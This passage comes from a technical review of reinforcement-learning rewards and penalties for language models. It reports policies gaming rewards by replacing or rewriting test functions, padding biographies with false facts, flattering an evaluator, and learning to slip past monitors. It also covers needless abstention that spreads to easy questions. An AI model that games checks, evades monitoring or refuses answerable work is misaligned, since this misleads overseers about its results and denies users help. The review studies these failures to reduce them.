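| AIME 2025, 1 | 6.1% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| AIME 2025, 256 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| AMC23, 1 | 41.0% | 62.6% | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.0% |
| AMC23, 256 | 100% | 92.5% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The policy trained only on wrong answers nearly matched GRPO at k = 1, even though its training never directly reinforced a correct answer. At k = 256, it did at least as well as the base model on all three tests, while the policy trained on right answers did worse on all three.

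The comparison on MATH is the most reliable of these. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems. The researchers also sampled exactly 256 attempts per problem, so one chance success is enough for a problem to count as solved at pass@256.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode switched off. Penalizing wrong answers raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% that the untrained model achieves with reasoning switched on. Rewarding right answers did not improve it. The researchers think this suggests that penalties can bring out abilities a model already has, while reinforcing its usual answers can suppress them.

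The experiments used only Qwen models. Performance declined when training on wrong answers continued for hundreds of steps, but it did not decline with the weighted version.

### Later tests on other models

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and got less favourable results. They tested training on only right or only wrong answers against DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both. Training on only wrong answers matched DAPO's pass@32 only on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a model much like the one in the original study. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind of answer alone damaged reasoning, and only training on both improved the reward consistently.

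Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess the answer without reasoning step by step when it trained only on right answers. When it trained only on wrong answers, it eventually produced garbled text, because the updates kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones.

These results weaken the case for using penalties alone, but not for giving them more weight than rewards. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, Tang and colleagues got the best validation results when they weighted right answers half as much as wrong ones.

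The choice of test can also reverse the result. *EAPO* (2026) trained one Qwen3-8B policy only on good answers and another only on poor ones. On open-ended questions, a language-model judge gave the first an average score of 0.783 and the second 0.544. But the second scored higher on two automatic measures, one of which counts words shared with a reference answer.

A wrong answer doesn't indicate which alternative is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes a safeguard for tasks where failing a check reliably shows that an answer is wrong, but passing doesn't prove it correct. The safeguard penalises failed answers more strongly when more answers in their group have passed, and ignores groups in which none passed.

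### Does training add new abilities?

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues dispute Yue and colleagues' conclusion. They argue that a model can learn to solve new problems while its overall pass@256 falls, because continued training on problems it can already solve makes it lose the ability to solve others.

Their own run shows the harm of training for too long. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the policy solved 64.3% of the training problems on at least seven of eight attempts.

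Chen and colleagues reason that one success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of 1/8, which makes pass@256 practically 100%, so further training on that problem can't improve it. But a problem with a true success rate of 1% also produces at least one success in eight attempts about 8% of the time. Its pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement.

Some evidence suggests that training can add abilities. Some problems that the base model failed on all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, although later in training more problems became unsolvable than became solvable. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

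The second piece of evidence is stronger. When the researchers updated the policy only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These updates could only make wrong answers less likely, because there were no correct answers to reinforce. The result supports Zhu and colleagues, but it also suggests that the safeguard above could discard useful training signal by ignoring groups with no successes.

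*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses mainly to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. On these problems, training can settle on a wrong approach before the policy produces a correct one.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving existing skills can make longer problems solvable. For example, if a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, about one attempt in 70,000 succeeds. At 95% per step, about one in 13 does. The first model could already produce the solution, but almost certainly not within 256 attempts.

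Pass@256 doesn't always fall, either. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still agree with Yue and colleagues that the training doesn't create new abilities, because the model's internal activity showed no improvement in recognising reasoning mistakes.

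Other evidence of narrowing doesn't depend on pass@k. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's solutions to a problem resemble each other more if the model was trained on that problem. The difference is consistent enough to help identify which problems developers used for training.

### Summaries that dwell on a few features

A reward for confidence can narrow a policy's output in a different way. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise LinkedIn members' profiles, professional records and job-search activity. A larger, fixed evaluator model read each summary and predicted whether the member would apply for a particular job.

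The researchers tried two rewards for this prediction. One was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The other was

log p(yes) − log p(no)

if the member had applied, and the same expression with its sign reversed if not. Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the evaluator gave to the two answers. The researchers limited this reward to between −4 and 6.

Suppose the member did apply. Raising p(yes) from 60% to 99% increases the second reward from about 0.4 to 4.6, while the first stays at 1. Raising it from 60% to 65% adds only about 0.2 to the second reward. The second reward therefore strongly favours the few details that make the evaluator very confident, even when its prediction is already correct.

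With this reward, the summaries focused on members' recent job-search activity and included little from the other sources. One summary of a system administrator repeatedly mentioned past applications, then described the member as highly relevant to any job in three broad categories. That claim looks like an attempt to raise the evaluator's confidence directly, so the run seems to combine narrowed effort with ordinary proxy gaming.

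A language model also graded the summaries, and people checked its scores and reasoning. Summaries produced with the confidence reward scored lower than those produced with the simpler reward on accuracy (84.7% versus 89.5%) and conciseness (75% versus 94%). Coverage, the share of input sources that a summary reflects, was nearly the same, at 80.1% and 80.7%. Coverage doesn't measure how much space each source received, so the evidence for narrowing comes mainly from Arora and colleagues' reading of the summaries.

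## Penalising detected cheating in coding tasks

In the mathematics experiments, the policy could not alter the program that checked its answers. In coding tasks, the policy's answer is a program, and running it can change the tests that determine the reward. Developers can close known loopholes. To guard against unknown ones, they can run a monitor during training and either penalise or discard the rollouts it flags. How well this works depends on the monitor's mistakes and on how often the policy can succeed without cheating.

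### A test the policy could replace

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) study three tasks in which Qwen3-4B, a small language model, learns to game its reward. The first is a coding task they introduced in December 2025. The model wrote Python solutions to medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. It earned a reward of 0.5 for correctly formatted code and 3 more if the code passed every test.

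The prompt named the function that would run the tests. If the policy's code defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real one, and a wrong solution could earn the full 3.5. The prompt did not mention this possibility.

Before training, the policy cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps. By step 200, it was cheating on about 79% of test problems, and in another 14% of cases it solved the problem correctly but replaced the test function anyway. The researchers had changed the function's name for this evaluation, so the policy had not just memorised it. When they trained the same model without the loophole, it cheated on about 0% of problems.

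### Fines and discarding

The researchers compared two responses to a flagged rollout. A fine subtracted 3 from its reward, which cancelled the payment for passing the tests. Discarding removed the rollout from the update, so it had no direct effect on the policy. They tried both with several monitors:

- A perfect monitor used the real tests to identify every cheat.
- Two degraded monitors flipped 10% or 30% of the perfect monitor's verdicts at random.
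- A probe, which is a simple classifier, read the policy's internal activations. The researchers had trained it on honest and cheating answers to similar problems.
- A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the problem and the answer.

Each combination had three training runs.

| Monitor | Flagged rollouts fined | Flagged rollouts discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | about 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 15% cheating on average, one run failed | more cheating than with fines |
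| Probe | 0% cheating, no run failed | one run failed |
| Judge | no run above 20% cheating | two runs failed |

Most runs either hardly cheated or ended up cheating on 40% to 60% of problems, so the 15% average for the three runs with the 90%-accurate monitor doesn't describe any one of them. If two of them hardly cheated, the third must have cheated on about 45% of problems.

Three runs are also too few to show that a method is reliable. A method that fails a third of the time would succeed in all three runs about 30% of the time. Chance could therefore explain why the probe, which was about 80% accurate during training, did better than the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. The researchers suggest that the probe did better because it detected early signs of cheating as well as the cheating itself.

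During training, the judge's verdicts were right only about half the time, but it still flagged 85% to 95% of cheats. Most of its mistakes were false alarms, which explains how its penalties could suppress cheating while seriously harming the policy's coding.

### Why one run with a 90%-accurate monitor failed

A cheat that the monitor caught kept the 0.5 for format, and a cheat that it missed earned 3.5. The average reward for cheating was therefore

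0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest but wrong answer normally earned 0.5, so cheating earned more than failing honestly. The monitor also wrongly flagged 10% of honest answers, which reduced their average reward by 0.3. The table shows the average rewards with this monitor under the penalty of 3 and under a penalty of 4.

| Kind of attempt | Fine of 3 | Fine of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 0.80 | −0.10 |
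| Honest, never succeeds | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Honest, succeeds 20% of the time | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Honest, succeeds 35% of the time | 1.25 | 1.15 |

With a penalty of 3, cheating has a higher expected reward than honest work on any problem that the policy solves less than 20% of the time. This follows from the deterrence condition in the economics of fines. Wong and colleagues put the policy's average success rate at about 35% when cheating usually takes hold, so honest work had the higher expected reward on the average problem but not on the hardest ones.

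Chance also played a part in the failed run. Around step 50, when cheats were still rare, the monitor happened to miss a few. This briefly raised the average reward for cheating above the average for all answers, so training reinforced cheating. By about step 100, cheats made up a fifth of the rollouts.

The researchers suggest that a penalty of 4 would probably have prevented this, though it would also have penalised each false alarm more heavily. The table is only a rough guide because GRPO compares rewards within a group and then rescales them.

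### What discarding leaves in place

Surprisingly, discarding every cheat still left 0.9% cheating, and the rate was slowly rising in some runs. The perfect monitor flagged an answer only if it failed the real tests and passed the policy's own version of them. A correct solution that also replaced the test function did not count as a cheat, so it stayed in the update and earned the full reward.

Suppose a group contains two cheats, two correct solutions and one honest failure, and one of the correct solutions also replaces the test function. These are the advantages before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

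| Answer | Replaces the test function | No monitor | Cheats discarded | Cheats fined 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat | yes | +0.6 | none | −1.2 |
| Cheat | yes | +0.6 | none | −1.2 |
| Correct | yes | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Correct | no | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Wrong | no | −2.4 | −2.0 | −1.2 |

The summed advantages of the three answers that replace the function roughly measure how training affects that habit. The sum is +1.8 without a monitor, +1.0 with discarding and −0.6 with fines. With discarding, training reinforces the habit less but does nothing to discourage it, whereas each fined cheat makes replacing the function less likely. A policy that still replaces the function will cheat whenever its solution is wrong.

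### What false alarms cost

With a perfect monitor, both fines and discarding produced a policy that coded at least as well as one trained without the loophole. Less accurate monitors led to worse coding. Across all runs, the correlation between a monitor's accuracy and the policy's final performance was 0.75 with fines and 0.83 with discarding.

The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the flagged answer is discarded or penalised. Suppose a group contains two correct answers and two wrong ones, and the monitor flags one of the correct answers. Discarding it leaves the other correct answer with an advantage of +2, so the policy learns from one success instead of two. Penalising it reduces its reward to 0.5, the same as a wrong answer, and its advantage becomes −0.75. The update then makes a correct solution less likely.

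A false alarm can also reinforce wrong answers. If all four answers fail without cheating and the monitor penalises one of them, that answer's reward drops to −2.5 and the other three each get an advantage of +0.75.

At equal monitor accuracy, policies trained by discarding flagged rollouts scored about 2.3 percentage points higher on coding than those trained with penalties. But discarding can fail badly if the monitor flags too many rollouts. In one run with the probe, discarding removed more than half of the rollouts. Correct answers were already rare, so the few cheats the probe missed dominated the update.

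### Redesigned monitors

In 2026, Wong and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps. Penalties based on a probe or a judge gave little protection, and the model still learned to cheat in most runs. The results probably differed from December's partly because the December probe was trained on examples of the same kind of cheating, while the new one was trained on other tasks. When the researchers again trained a probe on cheating from the coding task, penalties based on it suppressed cheating.

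Training against a detector can also teach a policy to evade it. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training.

They then redesigned their monitors for two further tasks. They lowered the threshold for flagging, which catches more gaming but causes more false alarms, and used a more capable judge. They also replaced some hard training problems with easier ones. For probes only, they discarded flagged rollouts instead of penalising them, which reverses the preference for penalties in the December results.

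In the first task, the policy answered patients' medical questions, each followed by a leading question that suggested a right or wrong answer. One leading question asked whether smoking strengthens the gums. The policy earned 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for endorsing the patient's mistake, which counted as gaming.

In the second task, the policy wrote short biographies of famous people. The reward combined the number of facts, the share that were true and the quality of the writing. The policy gamed it by adding many facts, including false ones, because the extra detail raised the reward more than the errors lowered it.

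| Task and monitor | Effect of the ordinary monitor on gaming | Effect of the redesigned monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe | none | down 22.4 points |
| Medical questions, judge | some reduction | down 23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | none | down 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | none | down 86.2 points |

Both redesigned monitors reduced gaming on the medical task to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The probe lowered medical performance by 1.2 points, and the judge did not affect it. The biography probe did much worse because it detected only about 30% of the false biographies that appeared during the policy's training, compared with 68% in its own training data.

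These results are more mixed than the first announcement suggested. An abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 reported that the redesigned monitors cut gaming in the two further tasks from 70–100% to 0%. The full paper, from November, claims only that some interventions reduced gaming to its level before training, and it says that none eliminated gaming without affecting performance.

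The researchers also used one small model and built the loopholes themselves, so they could measure gaming exactly and knew roughly what the monitors had to find.

### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

Qwen3-4B answered without writing out its reasoning first. More capable models often do write it out, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of cheating. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which penalising a model for what its reasoning revealed did not always stop the cheating, and made the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model was doing.

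As of September 2026, OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from automated graders. The graders therefore can't directly reward or penalise anything in the reasoning, so it stays more useful to people looking for problems. This protection may be incomplete, because Wong and colleagues also cite evidence that training on the final output alone can make the reasoning less informative.

### Cheating that retreats and returns

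The deterrence condition implies that cheating should be less attractive when the policy can earn more reward honestly. Wong and colleagues tested this by training on easier coding problems without a monitor. On their standard set, where the policy's initial success rate was 20%, all ten runs learned to cheat. On an easier set of the same size, where it was 49%, only six did. Training for twice as long on the easier set made little difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the cheating.

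Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found the same dependence on honest rewards. They gave two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, permission to rewrite the tests for LeetCode problems, but did not suggest that they use it. Cheating developed in three phases:

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, the policies often rewrote the tests, but their solutions usually failed the new tests too.
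2. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. Few of their solutions worked.
3. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, now in a way that let any solution pass, and cheating took over.

The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. A developer who checked only at step 20 would have seen cheating decline and might have concluded that the problem was going away on its own.

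To find out what brought the cheating back, Wu and Tang switched to easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never entered the third phase, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, from 50 to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner cheating returned. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of easy and hard problems, because the limit changed the supply of rewards for honest solutions without changing the problems.

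### Changing the advantage

Wu and Tang's remedy uses the policy's internal activations but does not require examples of cheating. They wrote pairs of sentences about situations outside programming. In one pair, someone who is paid for closing support tickets fixes the underlying problem in one sentence and closes the tickets without fixing anything in the other. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction. An answer's shortcut score measures how far its activations point in that direction, and the score separated cheating from honest answers very well.

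During training, the method expresses each answer's score as z, its distance from the group's average in standard deviations. It changes the rewards only of answers with a positive z, before GRPO calculates the advantages. Wu and Tang tried two formulas:

subtraction: r′ = r − αz

multiplication: r′ = r × (1 − ασ(z)).

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a successful cheat earns 3.5 and has a z of 1, while an honest failure earns 0.5 and has a negative z.

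| | Cheat, α = 1 | Cheat, α = 2 | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Multiplication | 0.94 | −1.62 | 0.5 |

Only multiplication with α = 2 gives this cheat a lower reward than an honest failure. Because σ(z) is above one half for every positive z, doubling it makes the reward negative. This fits the results for Phi-4-mini, where raising α from 1 to 2 under multiplication reduced cheating from 84.0% to 24.9%.

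The main experiments used α = 2 and compared the method with fines from a judge.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, cheating | Phi-4-mini, problems solved | Llama, cheating | Llama, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Judge with fines | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Shortcut score, subtraction | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Shortcut score, multiplication | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
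| No access to the tests in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Wu and Tang protected the tests when measuring the share of problems solved, so cheating could not raise it. Multiplication did best among the remedies, and it also reduced cheating in Qwen3-4B from 79.0% to 18.1%. But removing access to the tests worked much better than any of them. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler than their method and present the set-up as a way to study gaming.

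The shortcut direction barely changed during ordinary training, whether or not the policy learned to cheat. This does not show that the score stays accurate when it affects the reward. A correct solution also loses its reward if its score is high, as it does when a monitor raises a false alarm.

### Cheating learned before reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions from a stronger one before they begin reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few cheating examples among these solutions can have a large effect later. In its task, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and can cheat by changing the numbers, the target or the test.

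When the researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, so the data included the 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated. After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning made cheating common in several models that had avoided it before. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

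Khalifa and colleagues tested remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was a fine p for each detected cheat:

- a correct solution earned 1
- a cheat that passed the test earned 1 − p
- anything else earned 0.

The penalties tested were 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Even with the largest, detected cheating received more reward than an honest failure. By the deterrence condition, the largest penalty therefore deters cheating only if the policy solves more than a quarter of the problems honestly, and the smallest only if it solves more than three quarters. Larger penalties did suppress cheating better.

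Another remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts give the model permission to use the exploit and later prompts do not. The aim is for the model to learn to cheat only when a prompt allows it. The researchers also tried forbidding changes to the test in the prompts and removing every cheating example from the starting data.

| Remedy | Cheating | Problems actually solved |
|---|---|---|
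| Mild warning in the prompt | below 20% | about 40% |
| Strict warning in the prompt | below 20% | fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | below 20% | fell early, then partly recovered |
| Fines | below 20% | recovered and kept improving |
| Cleaned starting data | near zero | about 78%, the highest |

Inoculation prompting had also given uneven results in the December experiments with Qwen3-4B. Some runs rarely cheated after the researchers removed the permission to cheat, while others cheated almost all the time. The prompt that best prevented cheating also harmed coding performance the most. Earlier studies had found inoculation prompting more effective, but one of them measured a different outcome, whether cheating spread into wider misbehaviour.

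In Countdown-Code, cheating always involved changing a file, so a program could detect it perfectly by comparing the files before and after. Penalties in other settings often lack such reliable detection. The penalties in Countdown-Code also reduced cheating on other programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the share that a monitor flagged as cheating fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased.

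Cleaning the data requires a reliable check of each example, but only once, before training starts. It doesn't prevent cheating that the policy discovers for itself, as two of the eight models did here and Qwen3-4B did in the LeetCode task. Penalties can still apply to such cheating if a detector recognises it. Dynalize, which writes new penalties during training, is meant to cover habits nobody anticipated.

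### Cheating rates in released models

Models from the leading companies still differ widely in how often they game a task. In late 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of gaming with 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, gives these rates:

| Model | Developer | Gaming rate |
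|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates do not show which training signal reduced cheating, because the companies use different data, tasks, monitors and rewards. A low rate could come from penalties, cleaner starting data, better-protected tests or something else.

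*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models exploited shortcuts in tasks that involve using software tools, and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It also compares R1-Zero with a sibling model, DeepSeek-V3, to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. This comparison gives better evidence about training because the two models share a base model, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero.

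## Penalties for wrong answers

The penalties in the coding tasks applied only to cheating, so an honest wrong answer was penalized no more than giving up. On factual questions, the same rule encourages the policy to guess. Penalizing wrong answers can teach it to say "I don't know", but too large a penalty teaches it to say so even when it would probably answer correctly. Developers can also have the policy state its confidence in each answer and score that number.

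### Why guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. If the policy's best guess is right with probability p, guessing earns p on average, which is more than abstaining earns whenever p is above 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

GRPO passes this incentive on to the policy. In a group with one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is 0.25. Before any division by the standard deviation, the right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and the other three have −0.25, so the update discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly.

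Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two parts. First, learning to predict text produces errors even if all the text is true, because some facts follow no pattern. They expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. Second, later training could teach the model to abstain instead of making these errors, but developers want high scores on benchmarks that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

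### The confidence threshold

If a wrong answer costs λ, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is more than 0, the reward for abstaining, when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, set λ/(1 + λ) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

λ = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 by the paper's own formula, although the paper prints 2. The table shows the average reward for answering.

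| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model does better depends on the penalty. If it is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by answering only when it is confident enough.

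### Objections to the explanation

The argument shows that right-or-wrong grading discourages abstention, but not how much of the hallucination in released models comes from such grading. On this point, Kalai and colleagues rely on a survey of scoring rules rather than on models trained under different rules.

They also acknowledge that dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It leaves no place for a hedged answer and ignores how serious an error is, so a biography with one false sentence is marked wrong just like one with ten.

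*Innovation* (2026) points out a problem with Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, which the 2025 paper extends. The framework has no independent notion of truth, so if a model is trained on Wikipedia, any statement it produces that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem by dividing plausible statements into valid and erroneous ones.

A more practical objection is that the threshold assumes a test-taker who works out the best response, and a policy in training may never find it.

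### Three rewards instead of two

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained the models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward that treated abstentions as errors.

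The table gives the results for Llama when it could read retrieved documents. Each cell shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, with abstentions calculated as the remainder.

| Test | Original model | Right-or-wrong reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 48.8, 43.5, 7.7 | 60.3, 39.5, 0.2 | 56.6, 19.4, 24.0 |
| NaturalQuestions | 44.9, 50.7, 4.4 | 59.5, 40.5, 0.0 | 53.7, 24.9, 21.4 |
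| HotpotQA | 44.6, 49.0, 6.4 | 62.9, 37.0, 0.1 | 52.3, 14.9, 32.8 |
| MuSiQue | 12.5, 73.0, 14.5 | 26.1, 73.7, 0.2 | 15.0, 15.9, 69.1 |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. TruthRL made far fewer errors than the policy trained to answer everything, but also gave fewer correct answers. Some of this loss is intended, because with a penalty of 1, skipping a question scores better on average when the chance of answering correctly is below 50%. But on MuSiQue, TruthRL gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones, so it would have scored better by abstaining from every question.

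A language model graded the answers against reference answers. On CRAG, two other judge models found similar error rates for TruthRL, 20.2% and 18.2%. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL abstained on 84.5%, while the policy trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

### When the penalty is too large

Suppose a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a right answer has a reward of 1 and abstaining has a reward of 0, the appropriate penalty for a wrong answer is 1. A policy with a 60% chance of being right should then answer, because its average reward is 0.2. If designers set the penalty at 3, the average reward for answering is −0.6 and training favours abstention.

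This needless abstention is a form of narrowed effort, because the policy concentrates on questions it is already confident about. It can also stop the policy from improving. Once every rollout in a question's group abstains, the policy learns nothing from that group, even though further training might have raised its success rate on the question from 60% to 90%.

Wei and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying the reward for abstaining. In GRPO's original formula, adding a constant to every reward or rescaling them all has no effect, so each version is equivalent to scoring abstention as 0 and penalizing wrong answers.

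| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 3 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% avoided 3.6 points of errors but lost 6.1 points of correct answers. Wei and colleagues prefer the 50% version, which has the best score if an error subtracts as much as a correct answer adds. But whether a penalty is too large depends on how much harm errors do. If an error subtracts three times as much as a correct answer adds, the 75% version scores 50.5 − 3 × 15.8 = 3.1 and the 50% version scores −1.6.

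*TIAR* (2026) criticises TruthRL for fixing the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are. TIAR makes the reward for abstaining depend on the share of attempts that succeed, from 1 if none do to −1 if all do. This gives the policy a stronger reason to abstain on hard questions and to answer easy ones, but the threshold stays at 50%, because abstaining and answering both still earn 0 on average at that success rate.

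Needless abstention can also arise without penalties. R-Tuning, an earlier method, trains a model to write "I don't know" for questions it answered incorrectly before this training. In Wei and colleagues' tests, a model trained this way on CRAG abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K math problems, although the original model had solved 83.0% of them. A model trained with TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

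### Abstention that spreads to easy questions

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found that penalties for wrong answers can make a policy refuse even questions where answering would gain points. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points overall. The policy's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal.

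The researchers tracked 500 easy questions kept out of training. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering them fell from nearly 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When forced to answer, the policy was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 100%.

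Penalties on hard questions also lower the raw score for answering easy ones, because the same weights control the decision to answer on every question. If a is the probability of answering, each update to this raw score is proportional to a(1 − a). That factor is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so easy questions can soon do almost nothing to reverse the decline. The same factor weakens the pull of a KL penalty towards the original model.

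If answering everything earns −0.5 on average, a policy that stops answering raises its average reward to 0, so the problem looks like progress on the reward curve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10, but it recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900.

When a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, as it does with fines for rare cheating. Training then reinforces a right answer as strongly as it discourages a wrong one, so it favors answers that are right more than half the time, even if the designers chose a penalty of 9 to set the threshold at 90%.

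Che and colleagues point out that their findings don't contradict TruthRL's results. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, so its intended threshold is already 50%, and answering every question may not be a losing strategy on its training data.

The second explanation is less convincing for one of Wei and colleagues' runs. Without retrieved documents, the Qwen policy trained with the right-or-wrong reward got 35.3% of the CRAG test questions right and 64.5% wrong, so answering everything did lose points. TruthRL still answered about a third of the questions and got 24.9% right. This policy could phrase its refusals freely, which Che and colleagues did not test.

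### Scoring the stated confidence

A fixed penalty also trains the policy for only one threshold, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out. One earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. But if a policy always answers and gives a reliable confidence with each answer, users can set their own threshold afterwards.

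Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a method called RLCR. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The reward is

c − (q − c)².

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

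p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

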